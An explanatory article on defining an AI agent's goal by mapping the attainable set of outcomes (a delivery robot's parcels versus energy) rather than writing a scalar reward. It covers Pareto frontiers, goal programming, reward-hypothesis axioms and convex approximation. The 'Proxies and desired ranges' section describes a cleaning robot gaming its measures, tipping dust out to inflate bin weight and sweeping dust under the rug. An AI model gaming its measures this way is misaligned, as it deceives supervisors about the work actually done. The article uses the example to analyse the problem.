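# Specifying an AI agent's objective by exploring what it can attain, instead of writing a scalar reward

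## What it means to choose an objective from the attainable set

To choose an objective from the attainable set, the supervisor (the person or group who decides what the agent is for) looks at the combinations of results the agent can produce and picks one as the goal, instead of writing a formula that scores every possible result. Suppose a delivery robot is judged on the parcels it delivers in a day and the energy it uses. Its supervisor doesn't know how many parcels a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is worth, so any exchange rate the supervisor wrote down would be a guess. But if the supervisor learns that the robot can deliver 40 parcels using 5 kWh or 50 parcels using 9 kWh, choosing between them may be quite easy.

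The idea comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of operations research that deals with conflicting aims. *Feasible Goals Method* (Lotov, Bushenkov and Kamenev, 2001) describes the version that gave the idea its name in that field. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn behaviour by trial and error, have since developed a very similar idea.

### The robot's possibilities in numbers

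A criterion is one measured quantity by which the supervisor judges an outcome. A criterion vector lists the values that one way of behaving yields on all the criteria, so 40 parcels for 5 kWh is the vector (40, 5). A higher value is not always better. Using more energy is worse, and some criteria have a best value in the middle. For example, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose lakeside residents want the water level to stay within a range.

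The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (where the robot is, what it carries, how much charge it has), actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. In an ordinary MDP every step also yields a single number, the scalar reward, and designers build the agent to maximise the expected sum of these numbers. In the multi-objective MDP of Hayes and colleagues every step yields a list of numbers instead. Driving a short way and handing over a parcel might yield (1, 0.1). The criterion vector of a policy π is then its expected total,

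f(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π],

where r_t is the list at step t and T is the last step of the day. (For tasks with no natural end, later steps get a smaller weight so that the sum stays finite.) Suppose a round of the town centre always takes 5 kWh and delivers 45 parcels on four days out of five, but only 20 on the fifth because of roadworks. Its expected total is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40 parcels, so its vector is (40, 5). The average hides the bad days, which matters if the supervisor minds them.

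Say the robot has five policies.

| Policy | Parcels | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest streets only | 20 | 2 |
| Town centre | 40 | 5 |
| Town centre and suburbs | 50 | 9 |
| Town centre by a roundabout route | 35 | 6 |

The robot can also toss a coin each morning. Heads for the nearest streets and tails for the suburbs gives (35, 5.5) on average. With X for the set of all available policies, mixtures included, the attainable set is

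Y = f(X) = { f(π) : π in X },

that is, every criterion vector that some available policy produces. For the robot Y is a solid four-cornered shape with corners (0, 0), (20, 2), (40, 5) and (50, 9). The vector (50, 4) lies outside it, and no policy will deliver 50 parcels for 4 kWh however much anyone wants it. Real problems do not come with such a table. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, stresses that Y exists at the start only implicitly: an analyst can pick a decision, simulate it and find one point of the set, then another.

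Once each criterion has a direction of improvement, one vector in Y dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. For example, (40, 5) dominates (35, 6), so there is no reason to choose the roundabout route. Neither (40, 5) nor (50, 9) dominates the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. Here it is the bent line from (0, 0) through (20, 2) and (40, 5) to (50, 9).

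The Edgeworth-Pareto hull is Y together with every vector that is worse than some point of Y. For instance, it contains (20, 40), because delivering 20 parcels for 40 kWh is worse than delivering them for 2 kWh, even though 40 kWh may be more than the battery holds. If all the criteria are costs, the hull is the set of all sums of a point of Y and a vector with no negative entries. Lotov (2005), in *Approximation and Visualization of Pareto Frontier*, points out that the hull has exactly the same frontier as Y but lacks the dominated edges that clutter a picture. The hull is also less sensitive to small changes in the model. For example, a sixth policy that delivers 50.1 parcels for 12 kWh would be on the frontier, and a correction of 0.2 parcels would remove it from the frontier but change the hull only slightly.

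Y itself is also worth examining. Lotov (1981), in *Reachable Sets Approach to Multiobjective Problems*, argues that people picture a solid shape more easily than a curved surface in several dimensions, and that decision makers are sometimes interested in dominated points, as in games against others. Another reason is that some criteria are best at an intermediate value. The hull makes no sense for such a criterion because neither direction is always worse.

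### What the choice leaves unsaid

A utility function turns a criterion vector into a single number that expresses how much the supervisor values it. With u = parcels − 3 × energy, the town centre scores 25 and the suburbs 23. With u = parcels − 2 × energy, the town centre scores 30 and the suburbs 32, so the preferred option changes. A designer can build this sort of function directly into a scalar reward, with plus one for each parcel and minus three for each kWh.

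Choosing a price is difficult because the behaviour responds to it unevenly. For the robot, every energy price between 2.5 and about 6.7 parcels per kWh leads to the same town-centre round. Doubling the price from 3 to 6 therefore changes nothing, while lowering it from 2.6 to 2.4 makes the robot use 4 kWh more every day. Hayes and colleagues describe the common practice as a cycle in which engineers guess a reward, watch the resulting policy and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. They call this "semi-blind" because the engineers see only the policies that their guesses produce and may miss a much better one.

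A supervisor who picks from the attainable set still has an exchange rate between parcels and energy. Choosing (40, 5) over (20, 2) means accepting 3 kWh more for 20 more parcels, and choosing it over (50, 9) means refusing 4 kWh more for 10 more. If the supervisor's utility is a weighted sum, its exchange rate must lie in the same range, from 2.5 to 6.7 parcels per kWh. The choice determines only as much of the utility function as the decision needs, and the supervisor never has to state that function. Whether people choose better this way is an empirical question, but Lotov and colleagues assume that users who dislike answering detailed questions about their preferences will still agree to name a preferred combination.

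### Before, during or after

Methods for decisions with several criteria differ most in when the supervisor's preferences come in. (A few methods use no preferences at all.)

A supervisor can state preferences before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. Fixed weights work this way, and so does a utility function that an analyst elicits by asking the supervisor to compare hypothetical outcomes. Classical goal programming does too, with the supervisor setting a target for each criterion and a program searching for the decision that comes closest to those targets. Stating preferences early saves computation because the computer has only one problem to solve.

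Interactive methods collect the supervisor's preferences during the search. A program proposes a solution, the supervisor reacts, and the program uses the reaction to propose another. In the reinforcement learning variant that Hayes and colleagues describe, the agent learns about its environment and the supervisor's preferences at the same time.

The remaining option is to compute the attainable set, or its frontier, before asking the supervisor to choose. This suits a group that has not yet agreed on a compromise, or a supervisor whose preferences are not consistent enough to write down. It also suits people who change their minds. If electricity becomes expensive, the robot's supervisor can pick a different point from the same set without retraining anything.

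Asking for the supervisor's preferences afterwards requires extra computation, much of it spent on possibilities the supervisor would never consider. In *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method*, the first chapter of the 2001 book, approximating the hull accounts for about 99 percent of the computing effort. The same chapter dismisses utility elicitation and most interactive methods as too tedious for wide use, though that judgement deserves some discount because it comes from people promoting a rival method. Hayes and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that the frontier is often too large to compute in full, and that developers should first collect what they already know about the user's utility and use it to narrow the search. The two positions are closer than they look, because a preference as simple as requiring the robot to deliver at least 30 parcels removes half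 the work without anyone having to decide how much energy a parcel is worth.

### What goes wrong with a goal named blindly

The Feasible Goals Method grew out of a specific complaint about goal programming. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give the classical procedure in its exact form. The supervisor names an aspiration level aᵢ for each criterion i. Any decision then has a shortfall dᵢ⁻ and an excess dᵢ⁺ relative to that level, at least one of which is zero. The program chooses the decision that minimises the weighted sum

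Σᵢ (wᵢ⁻ dᵢ⁻ + wᵢ⁺ dᵢ⁺),

where the weights w are non-negative. Other versions minimise squared deviations, or the largest single weighted deviation.

Suppose the robot's supervisor, who has never seen the attainable set, asks for 50 parcels at 4 kWh. That goal is unattainable, so the program returns the closest attainable point. Minimising the sum of the deviations in parcels and kWh, weighted equally, gives 50 parcels at 9 kWh, more than twice the energy requested. Minimising the largest deviation gives roughly 46 parcels at 7.6 kWh. If someone records energy in units of 100 watt-hours, each kWh of excess counts ten times as much, and minimising the sum gives about 33 parcels at 4 kWh. Only the measure of distance changed between these results, and *Introduction of the Feasible Goals Method* raises this objection, that the result may depend more on the distance than on the goal. The supervisor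 could fix the problem by choosing the weights carefully, but that requires deciding how many parcels a kWh is worth, which the supervisor could not do in the first place.

A goal can also be too modest. Suppose the supervisor asks for 30 parcels a day at 5 kWh. A suitable mixture of policies attains this goal, so the distance is zero and the program stops, without reporting that the same 5 kWh could have delivered 40. Wierzbicki connects this with the economist Herbert Simon's account of how people in organisations decide, in which they form aspirations from experience and stop looking once they have met them. That account may describe people accurately, but software designed to stop in the same way would deliver ten fewer parcels a day than it could in this example.

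Goal programming can return a wasteful answer even when the goal is unattainable. In an example by Ogryczak and Lahoda, both criteria are to be minimized and the frontier is the segment from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The supervisor sets an unattainable goal of (0, 3). Under all the usual distance measures, goal programming accepts (1, 3) as an optimal answer, although (1, 2) is equally good on the first criterion and better on the second.

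One of several fixes researchers have tried is to allow only goals far beyond the attainable set. This guarantees an undominated result but, as Wierzbicki observes, loses the appeal of naming a goal one could hope to meet. In 1980 he instead proposed treating the named vector as a reference point and changing what "close" means. If the point is out of reach, the program comes as near as it can on all criteria evenly. If the point is on the frontier, the program returns it exactly, and if the point can be improved on, the program improves on it. The Feasible Goals Method shows the supervisor the attainable set before asking for a goal. The supervisor can then see that 50 parcels at 4 kWh is out of reach, and what they would give up by asking for 30 at 5. This holds only to the extent that the picture is accurate, which is a serious condition when the picture comes from an agent's own learning.

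### How the idea developed

Laying out the possibilities before choosing among them is about as old as goal programming. Gass and Saaty (1955), in *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, gave an algorithm for linear problems with two objectives that finds all the solutions as the relative weight of the objectives varies. This amounts to tracing the frontier from corner to corner. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson published the essence of goal programming in the same year, according to Steuer and Zionts in *Short MCDM History*, though the name first appeared in a 1961 book by Charnes and Cooper. By 1967, *Solving Bicriterion Mathematical Programs* had extended the two-objective approach beyond linear problems, producing part of the trade-off curve as a by-product.

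Problems with three or more criteria were much harder. Direct extensions of Gass and Saaty's approach produced long lists of corner points in several dimensions, which hardly anyone could interpret. At the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Nikita Moiseev and Germogen Pospelov had been urging since the 1960s that decision makers should see the whole range of feasible goals. Their colleague Alexander Lotov took up the idea. He started with the reachable set from control theory, which contains every state a controller can steer a system into by a given time, and generalised it to the set of every combination of objective values that a decision can produce. His first results on these generalised reachable sets date from 1972 and 1973. The Soviet State Planning Agency used the method in the 1980s to select national goals. The picture-based version became the Feasible Goals Method,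 which mainly uses decision maps (families of trade-off curves) to display the options.

Researchers were already studying multi-objective MDPs in the early 1980s, and the idea reached reinforcement learning through that work. Hayes and colleagues' decision support scenario is essentially the same procedure. An algorithm learns a set of policies, and the user compares what they achieve and picks one. This set is usually a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function in a given class. For the robot, the four policies at the corners of Y cover every weighted sum of parcels and energy, and mixing them produces the rest of the frontier. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* presents a related project in which the supervisor names constraints on the result instead of a quantity to maximise.

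Lotov's method takes a mathematical model and a list of criteria for granted. A learned agent may come with neither, so the full procedure needs extra steps at both ends:

1. Decide whether a scalar reward would do after all, and if not, choose the criteria.
2. Compute the attainable set from a model, or learn it from experience.
3. Show the set to the supervisor.
4. Let the supervisor pick a goal.
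5. Turn the goal into a policy.
6. Check what the agent actually achieves against the goal.

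## Deciding whether a scalar reward will do, and choosing the criteria

Working out what an agent can attain takes computing time and the supervisor's attention, and a designer who already has a good scalar reward can skip it. Suppose customers pay a delivery firm €2 per parcel, electricity costs €0.30 per kWh, and the firm cares only about the difference, so the reward is profit. Serving the town centre and suburbs makes €97.30 a day, compared with €78.50 for the town centre alone, so the designer can choose between them without a picture of what the agent can attain.

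Most supervisors also care about things that have no price. People who argue over whether a scalar reward can still represent what supervisors care about often fail to separate three claims: that a suitable reward exists, that somebody can write it down, and that it stays right when preferences change. These claims differ because a suitable reward can exist that nobody can write down, and a reward that was right last year can be wrong today.

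### When a suitable reward exists

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the most ambitious case for scalar reward. They propose that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, planning, language and the other abilities of intelligence because it needs them to get the reward. For example, a squirrel that only has to avoid hunger must still recognise good nuts and remember where it hid them. The game-playing program AlphaZero discovered new openings in Go when its only reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. They also think the choice of reward matters little for developing these abilities. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help it and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

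This hypothesis is about where abilities come from, but the supervisor wants to know whether the agent will do the right thing with them. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may become very capable and still use its abilities to collect pebbles. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis is more relevant here. It holds that maximising expected total reward can capture everything people mean by goals. Silver and colleagues distinguish the two hypotheses, but they do hold that a scalar reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

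Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out the conditions under which Sutton's claim is true. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the supervisor prefers one or is indifferent.
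- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on t.

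The first four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard basis for maximising expected utility. By themselves they guarantee only one number for each whole history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that an agent with such preferences may have to consult its entire past before each decision. The fifth axiom allows the number to break up into rewards for single steps. Preferences satisfy all five exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ, between 0 and 1, such that

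u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, and the supervisor prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected u. This r is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. The result also covers a supervisor who sees more than the agent does.

Some ordinary goals break these axioms. Suppose the supervisor wants as many parcels as possible with average energy use of at most 5 kWh a day. The town centre round (40, 5) is better than the suburbs round (50, 9), which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot goes out. The town centre round averages (20, 2.5) and the suburbs round (25, 4.5). Both are within the limit, so the supervisor now prefers the suburbs. This reversal violates independence. No scalar reward can reproduce it, because giving both rounds the same chance of being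 cancelled doesn't change which has the higher expected reward. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form, and another showing that such limits also violate continuity.

Preferences that break the axioms don't seem irrational in the energy case, although a defender of scalar reward could argue that they are. A firm with a monthly energy allowance has a good reason to let the robot's work on one day depend on how much energy it uses on other days.

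Whether a scalar reward can represent risk aversion depends on what the state contains. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses a further 0 or 1. If the supervisor subtracts a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance in the total, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can produce this behaviour if the state records the first number, but not otherwise.

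Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) similarly found, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that sometimes no reward can make every policy in an acceptable set better than every policy outside it. Suppose the delivery robot may go out by the river and back over the hill, or the other way round, but must not use the same road twice. Let the rewards for going out be a (river) and b (hill), and for coming back c (river) and d (hill). The allowed trips score a + d and b + c, and the forbidden ones a + c and b + d. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the forbidden trips can't both score lower than both allowed ones. The fix is again to add memory, so that the state records the road taken on the way out and the reward can penalize repeating it.

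Measuring two criteria avoids the same problem without extra memory. Counting river legs and hill legs separately gives (1, 1) for both allowed trips and (2, 0) or (0, 2) for the forbidden ones. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector of Markov rewards. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that takes the river both ways on half its days and the hill both ways on the rest also averages (1, 1), without ever making an allowed trip.

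The remaining gap is completeness, because a supervisor may have no ranking between two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent between them. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. In general, a reward also cannot encode a strict priority, such as never giving up any safety for any amount of speed, because such a priority violates continuity.

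A suitable scalar reward therefore exists for many goals, and for even more when the agent has more memory. If the only issue were whether such a reward exists, a designer could reasonably start with a scalar and look for something else when it failed.

### Writing the reward down

Silver and colleagues observe that a designer can in principle encode any behaviour by choosing a reward to induce it, which is a quick reply to the objection that a reward can't express the behaviour someone wants. For example, if the supervisor has picked a policy π from the attainable set, the designer can give the agent +1 whenever it does what π would do and −1 otherwise. The highest possible total over T steps is then T, and the agent gets it only by following π.

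This works for any deterministic policy, except that two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches get the same score, which Abel and colleagues note is harmless. It works less well for mixtures of policies. If the supervisor picks a point that requires the robot to go to the suburbs on a quarter of its days, any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes both of the policies in it optimal, so the agent has no reason to keep to that proportion.

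A more serious limitation is that the reward can be written only after someone has chosen π. To make that choice, they had to know that π delivers 40 parcels for 5 kWh, and what the alternatives deliver. The +1s and −1s also record which actions the supervisor wanted, but not why, so if the town closes a bridge, the agent still gets its +1 for driving towards it.

Abel and colleagues' general method for constructing rewards also starts from a list of acceptable policies. It calculates how often each one visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program then finds a reward that ranks the acceptable policies highest, or determines that none exists. The computation is relatively fast, taking polynomial time, but the supervisor must first draw up the list of acceptable policies, which is the hard part.

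The supervisor also has to know which environments the agent will work in. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

Designers usually write the reward without having seen the outcomes. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers on how hard it is to choose a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. They also cite a finding that the rewards people give in person tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just on what it has done in the current state. People who give rewards this way aren't following a fixed reward function that an engineer could copy.

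Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) make this difficulty one of their main points in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a long reply to Silver and colleagues. They expect that designers will typically find it easier to specify several rewards than to design one that captures everything. That is plausible, since counting parcels and metering energy are easier than deciding how much energy a delivered parcel is worth, but they offer it as a judgement without an experiment (a user study that compares goals with rewards comes later, under finding a goal by dialogue). They also concede that practical difficulties don't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is theoretical. That seems right to me, though a proof that a reward exists is likewise little help to someone who has to write it.

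### When preferences change

If fuel becomes much more expensive, the designers of an autonomous vehicle with a handcrafted scalar reward have to redefine the reward and retrain the vehicle. Vamplew and colleagues use this example to argue for an agent that learns policies for many weightings in advance, so that it can switch between them immediately. The delivery robot's supervisor can make the same kind of switch by picking another point.

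Being able to change an agent's objective without retraining it matters more when retraining is difficult. Retraining a small simulated robot on a new reward is no great burden if it learns overnight, but retraining an agent that learns on real roads might be. The flexible agent also needs more training at the start, because it learns many policies, of which its owner may use only one or two.

Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation and prefer to solve the general problem of maximising cumulative reward. Vamplew and colleagues answer that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so any method for vectors also handles scalars, while reducing a vector to a scalar loses information. They are right on the formal point. They add that some solutions on the frontier can never come out best under a weighted sum, for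 geometric reasons that belong with the discussion of how to compute the set.

Exploring the attainable set seems worth the extra work when the supervisor can't state an exchange rate between criteria with any confidence, expects it to change, or has a goal that includes a limit or a desired range. The work is wasted on chess or on a firm that wants only profit. Exploring also helps only with quantities that somebody has decided to measure, so a vehicle that never recorded noise can't adapt when the neighbours complain about it.

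### What the criteria leave out

Suppose a household robot has two cleaning policies that both remove 90 percent of the dust in 20 minutes. One always steers around the vase in the hall, while the other brushes past it and breaks it in 3 runs out of 100. If the criteria are dust removed and time taken, both policies have the vector (90, 20), so a supervisor who studies the attainable set sees them as a single point.

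The map f from policies to criterion vectors keeps only what the criteria measure. Two policies that both map to (90, 20) become distinguishable when breakages per run is added as a third criterion, because their vectors are then (90, 20, 0) and (90, 20, 0.03). The two-criterion set is a projection of the three-criterion set, so points that differ only in breakages project to the same point.

An algorithm that keeps one policy for each point may keep either of these, and the supervisor can't tell which. A missing criterion can also make a trade-off look like a plain improvement. If brushing past the vase saves a minute, the careless policy has the vector (90, 19), which dominates (90, 20), so the careful policy disappears from the frontier. If breakages are included as a criterion, neither policy dominates the other, and the supervisor can decide whether saving a minute is worth a 3 percent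 chance of a broken vase.

Scalar rewards have this problem too, since a reward for dust and time also leaves out the vase. Unlike a scalar reward, though, the attainable set may mislead by looking like a full account of the options.

Averages can hide things in the same way, and adding another criterion often fixes this. The probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so any event identifiable from the agent's records can become a criterion. The delivery robot's supervisor could add the share of days on which the robot delivers fewer than 30 parcels. The town-centre round with roadworks on one day in five scores 0.2, while a round that delivers 40 parcels every day scores 0.

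### Proxies and desired ranges

Many criteria are proxies for something harder to measure. The weight of dust in the robot's bin is a proxy for a clean floor, and a robot can raise the recorded weight by tipping the dust out and sweeping it up again. A supervisor would probably notice a report that the robot had collected 180 percent of the dust in the flat. If a camera measures how clean the floor is instead, a robot that sweeps dust under the rug might achieve a believable 95 percent.

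The attainable set does not protect against this. A policy that exploits a faulty measure dominates policies that don't if it scores higher on that measure and equally well on all the others. Such policies therefore tend to be on the frontier, where supervisors look for a goal.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, suggest that using several criteria might at least reduce the problem. They start from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the measures are only loosely correlated and the agent may not let any one dominate, they expect it not to optimize any single measure too hard. They say they didn't test this. Using several criteria would help with the rug only if another criterion, such as dust levels a week later, got worse when the robot cheated.

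For a criterion with a desired range, like the reservoir's water level, the supervisor can look at the attainable set itself, or an analyst can convert the criterion into one that has a direction of improvement. Smith and colleagues use the distance from a set-point, with a minus sign so that higher is better. For a room that should stay between 18 and 22 °C, the distance at temperature x is

d(x) = max(0, 18 − x, x − 22).

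If the temperature is averaged before taking the distance, a room that spends half its time at 10 °C and half at 30 °C averages 20 °C and gets a distance of 0. Taking the distance at each moment and then averaging gives 8 degrees, which describes the room much better. The conversion treats too cold and too hot as equally bad. When one side is far worse, as with drought and flooding, it's better to use two criteria, one for each side.

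### How many criteria, and whose

These are reasons to add criteria, but there are also good reasons to have few. Lotov advises at most seven. A grid with ten levels per criterion has a thousand cells for three criteria and ten million for seven, and the supervisor has to make sense of the result. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that most learning research considers only two to four objectives and that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of them. They point out that this could be too few. For example, representing the basic human values in one well-known psychological theory would take ten objectives.

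There are ways of shortening the list without simply forgetting the vase:

- If two criteria have a known exchange rate, add them up. Electricity and repairs can both go into a single cost in euros.
- If the supervisor would reject any policy beyond some level, make that level a fixed limit. "At most one breakage in 1,000 runs" stays in the computation but needs no axis in the picture.
- If a criterion hardly varies among the available policies, leave it out of the picture but go on recording it.

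Dropping a criterion because it has always moved together with another is riskier. For example, the weight in the bin and the cleanliness of the floor may stop moving together if the robot finds a policy that changes one without the other.

Stakeholders in the agent may care about different things, such as parcels and energy for the delivery firm and blocked pavements for people with pushchairs. To take everyone into account, Vamplew and colleagues require that the criteria cover every aspect any stakeholder considers relevant, and that the choice of policy reflect all their interests. The first condition is easier to satisfy, because people who will never agree on how many parcels a blocked pavement is worth can still agree to measure both. Leaving blocked pavements out of the criteria settles the dispute in the firm's favour before anyone has seen the options.

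The supervisor can shorten the list by giving each stakeholder one criterion, their own overall satisfaction, and choosing the policy with a rule that protects the worst-off. One such rule, the generalised Gini function, sorts the satisfactions from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, satisfactions of 5 and 4 score 4.3, while 8 and 2 score only 3.8 despite the higher total. But each person must first reduce their own concerns to one number, which is what the supervisor couldn't do at the outset. A single number also hides the reasons for disagreement. If residents score an option at 2, the supervisor doesn't learn that the problem is the pavement and that a slightly different route would fix it.

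Engineers usually draft the list of criteria but are a poor choice to approve it. The 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues notes that the engineers of a self-driving car are most likely neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for its use.

### Testing for a missing criterion

If the criteria cover everything the supervisor cares about, the supervisor must be indifferent between any two policies with the same criterion vector. To test this, a designer can pick a point in the attainable set, find several policies that produce it by different means, and ask the supervisor to choose between them. A firm preference shows that the criteria omit something the supervisor cares about, and the supervisor's reason for it usually suggests what to measure.

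The point (35, 5.5) is a good one to try this on with the delivery robot. In a month of 22 working days, the robot can reach it by serving the nearest streets on 11 days and the town centre and suburbs on the other 11. It can also reach it by serving the town centre alone on 8 days, serving the town centre and suburbs on 9, and staying parked on the remaining 5. Both schedules deliver 770 parcels for 121 kWh. If a supervisor objects to the five days without deliveries, the number of such days is another criterion.

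The test works best at points slightly inside the frontier, because there may be only one policy that attains a corner. In a larger problem, an analyst could search for policies that match on all the criteria but differ as much as possible in the states they visit. Exact matches will be rare when the values are estimates, so the supervisor should check that a small difference in parcels or energy doesn't explain the preference.

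The test can reveal a missing criterion but can't show that the list is complete, mainly because rare events are easy to miss. A supervisor who watches 20 runs of the careless cleaning policy has a 54 percent chance of seeing no breakage, and it takes 99 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Logs of everything the robot moved or damaged are therefore more useful than a few recordings. People may also prefer one policy for a reason they would drop on reflection, perhaps because its movements look more natural, so not every preference should become a criterion.

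Some missing criteria will be noticed only once the system is in use. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. They want the system to defer to a responsible human, or to shut down safely if it can't reach one. This requires the system to recognise that the situation is outside its experience, and a system that has no measure of animal safety could easily take the parrot for an ordinary obstruction. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a three-page summary of their argument, proposes reviews at regular intervals and after incidents, with an overseer who can revise the model, the utility function or the set of policies. Adding a criterion at that stage takes little work if the agent's logs contain the raw events, because an analyst can then calculate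 the new value for every policy already tried. If the events weren't recorded, the agent has to repeat the runs.

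## Computing the attainable set from a known model

Once the criteria are settled, an analyst who has a model of the task can compute the criterion vector of any policy without running it in the world. Most policies do badly on every criterion, so simulating them one by one would reveal little about how far the attainable set Y extends. The analyst can learn more by using an optimiser to find extremes, such as the most parcels, the least energy, or the best compromise under some weighting of the two. If Y is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, enough of these extremes determine it completely.

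### Closing in from both sides

Choose a list of weights w, one for each of the m criteria, and find the policy whose vector y has the highest weighted sum w·y = w₁y₁ + … + w_m y_m. Call that highest value g(w). The optimal vector is attainable, because the optimiser has found a policy that produces it. No attainable vector has a weighted sum above g(w), so all of Y also lies in the half-space

{ y : w·y ≤ g(w) },

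whose flat boundary touches Y at the optimal vector.

Repeating this with other weights gives the analyst a list of points and a list of half-spaces. The convex hull of the points (the smallest convex set that contains them) is an inner approximation of Y, so every vector in it is attainable. The intersection of the half-spaces is an outer approximation of Y, so every vector outside it is unattainable.

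For the delivery robot, maximising parcels gives (50, 9) and minimising energy gives (0, 0). The inner approximation is the line between these points. The outer approximation is everything with at most 50 parcels and at least 0 kWh, which still includes delivering 50 parcels with no energy. The third optimisation uses the weight on energy that makes both points score 0, which is 50/9 or about 5.6 parcels per kWh. It returns (40, 5), which scores 12.2, so every attainable vector must satisfy parcels − 5.6 × energy ≤ 12.2. Together, the three optimisations show that the minimum energy for 20 parcels is between 1.4 and 2.5 kWh, and the true value is 2 kWh.

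The analyst then tries the exchange rate at which each neighbouring pair of points ties. At 8 parcels per kWh, where (0, 0) and (40, 5) tie, the optimiser finds a better point, (20, 2). At 2.5, where (40, 5) and (50, 9) tie, it finds nothing better, so the line between them is an edge of Y. Two more optimisations, at 10 and 6.7, confirm the remaining edges of the frontier, bringing the total to seven optimisations. An eighth, with the signs reversed, would confirm the dominated edge from (0, 0) to (50, 9), which matters only to a supervisor who wants to see the whole of Y.

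The usual measure of error is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Because Y lies between the two approximations, the distance between them is an upper limit on each one's error, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing Y. The corner of the outer approximation that is farthest from the inner one shows where to optimise next. Distances that mix parcels and kWh depend on the units, so it makes sense to rescale each criterion first, for example to a percentage of its range.

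All this assumes that the optimiser finds the optimum. If it stops early, the point it returns is still attainable, but the half-space drawn through that point may cut off attainable vectors. The inner approximation is therefore safer when the optimiser is imperfect.

### How many points it takes

A square drawn inside a circle of radius 1 misses the circle by 0.29 at the worst place. An octagon misses by 0.076 and a 16-sided polygon by 0.019, so doubling the number of corners cuts the error to about a quarter. Hoehner (2025), in *From Circles to Convex Bodies*, explains how this carries over to more dimensions. A flat piece departs from a smooth curved surface by roughly the square of its own width. The surface of an m-dimensional set has m − 1 dimensions, so N pieces that cover it have a width of about N^(−1/(m−1)). The error is therefore of order

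N^(−2/(m−1))

for the best approximation with N vertices from inside, or with N flat faces from outside. The effort needed to improve the approximation grows quickly with the number of criteria.

| Criteria | Points needed to halve the error | Points needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as many | 3.2 times as many |
| 3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 7 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

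No method can beat this rate for smooth sets whose boundary curves everywhere. Results from the 1970s show that every convex set, including those with corners or flat sides, has an approximation with N vertices that does at least this well.

Whether the analyst gets this rate in practice depends on how they choose the weights. Kamenev (2018), in *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes*, notes that if the analyst fixes all the directions in advance, the error for some convex set will shrink only as N^(−1/(m−1)). Halving the error could then take 4 times as many directions for three criteria and 64 times as many for seven. Adaptive methods, which use earlier results to choose the next direction as in the robot example, can reach the faster rate, but Kamenev warns that they are sensitive to calculation errors and complicated to program. He instead surrounds the set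 with evenly spread points and finds the attainable vector nearest to each one. The directions from those vectors to the outside points give half-spaces that achieve the faster rate, even though the outside points are fixed from the start.

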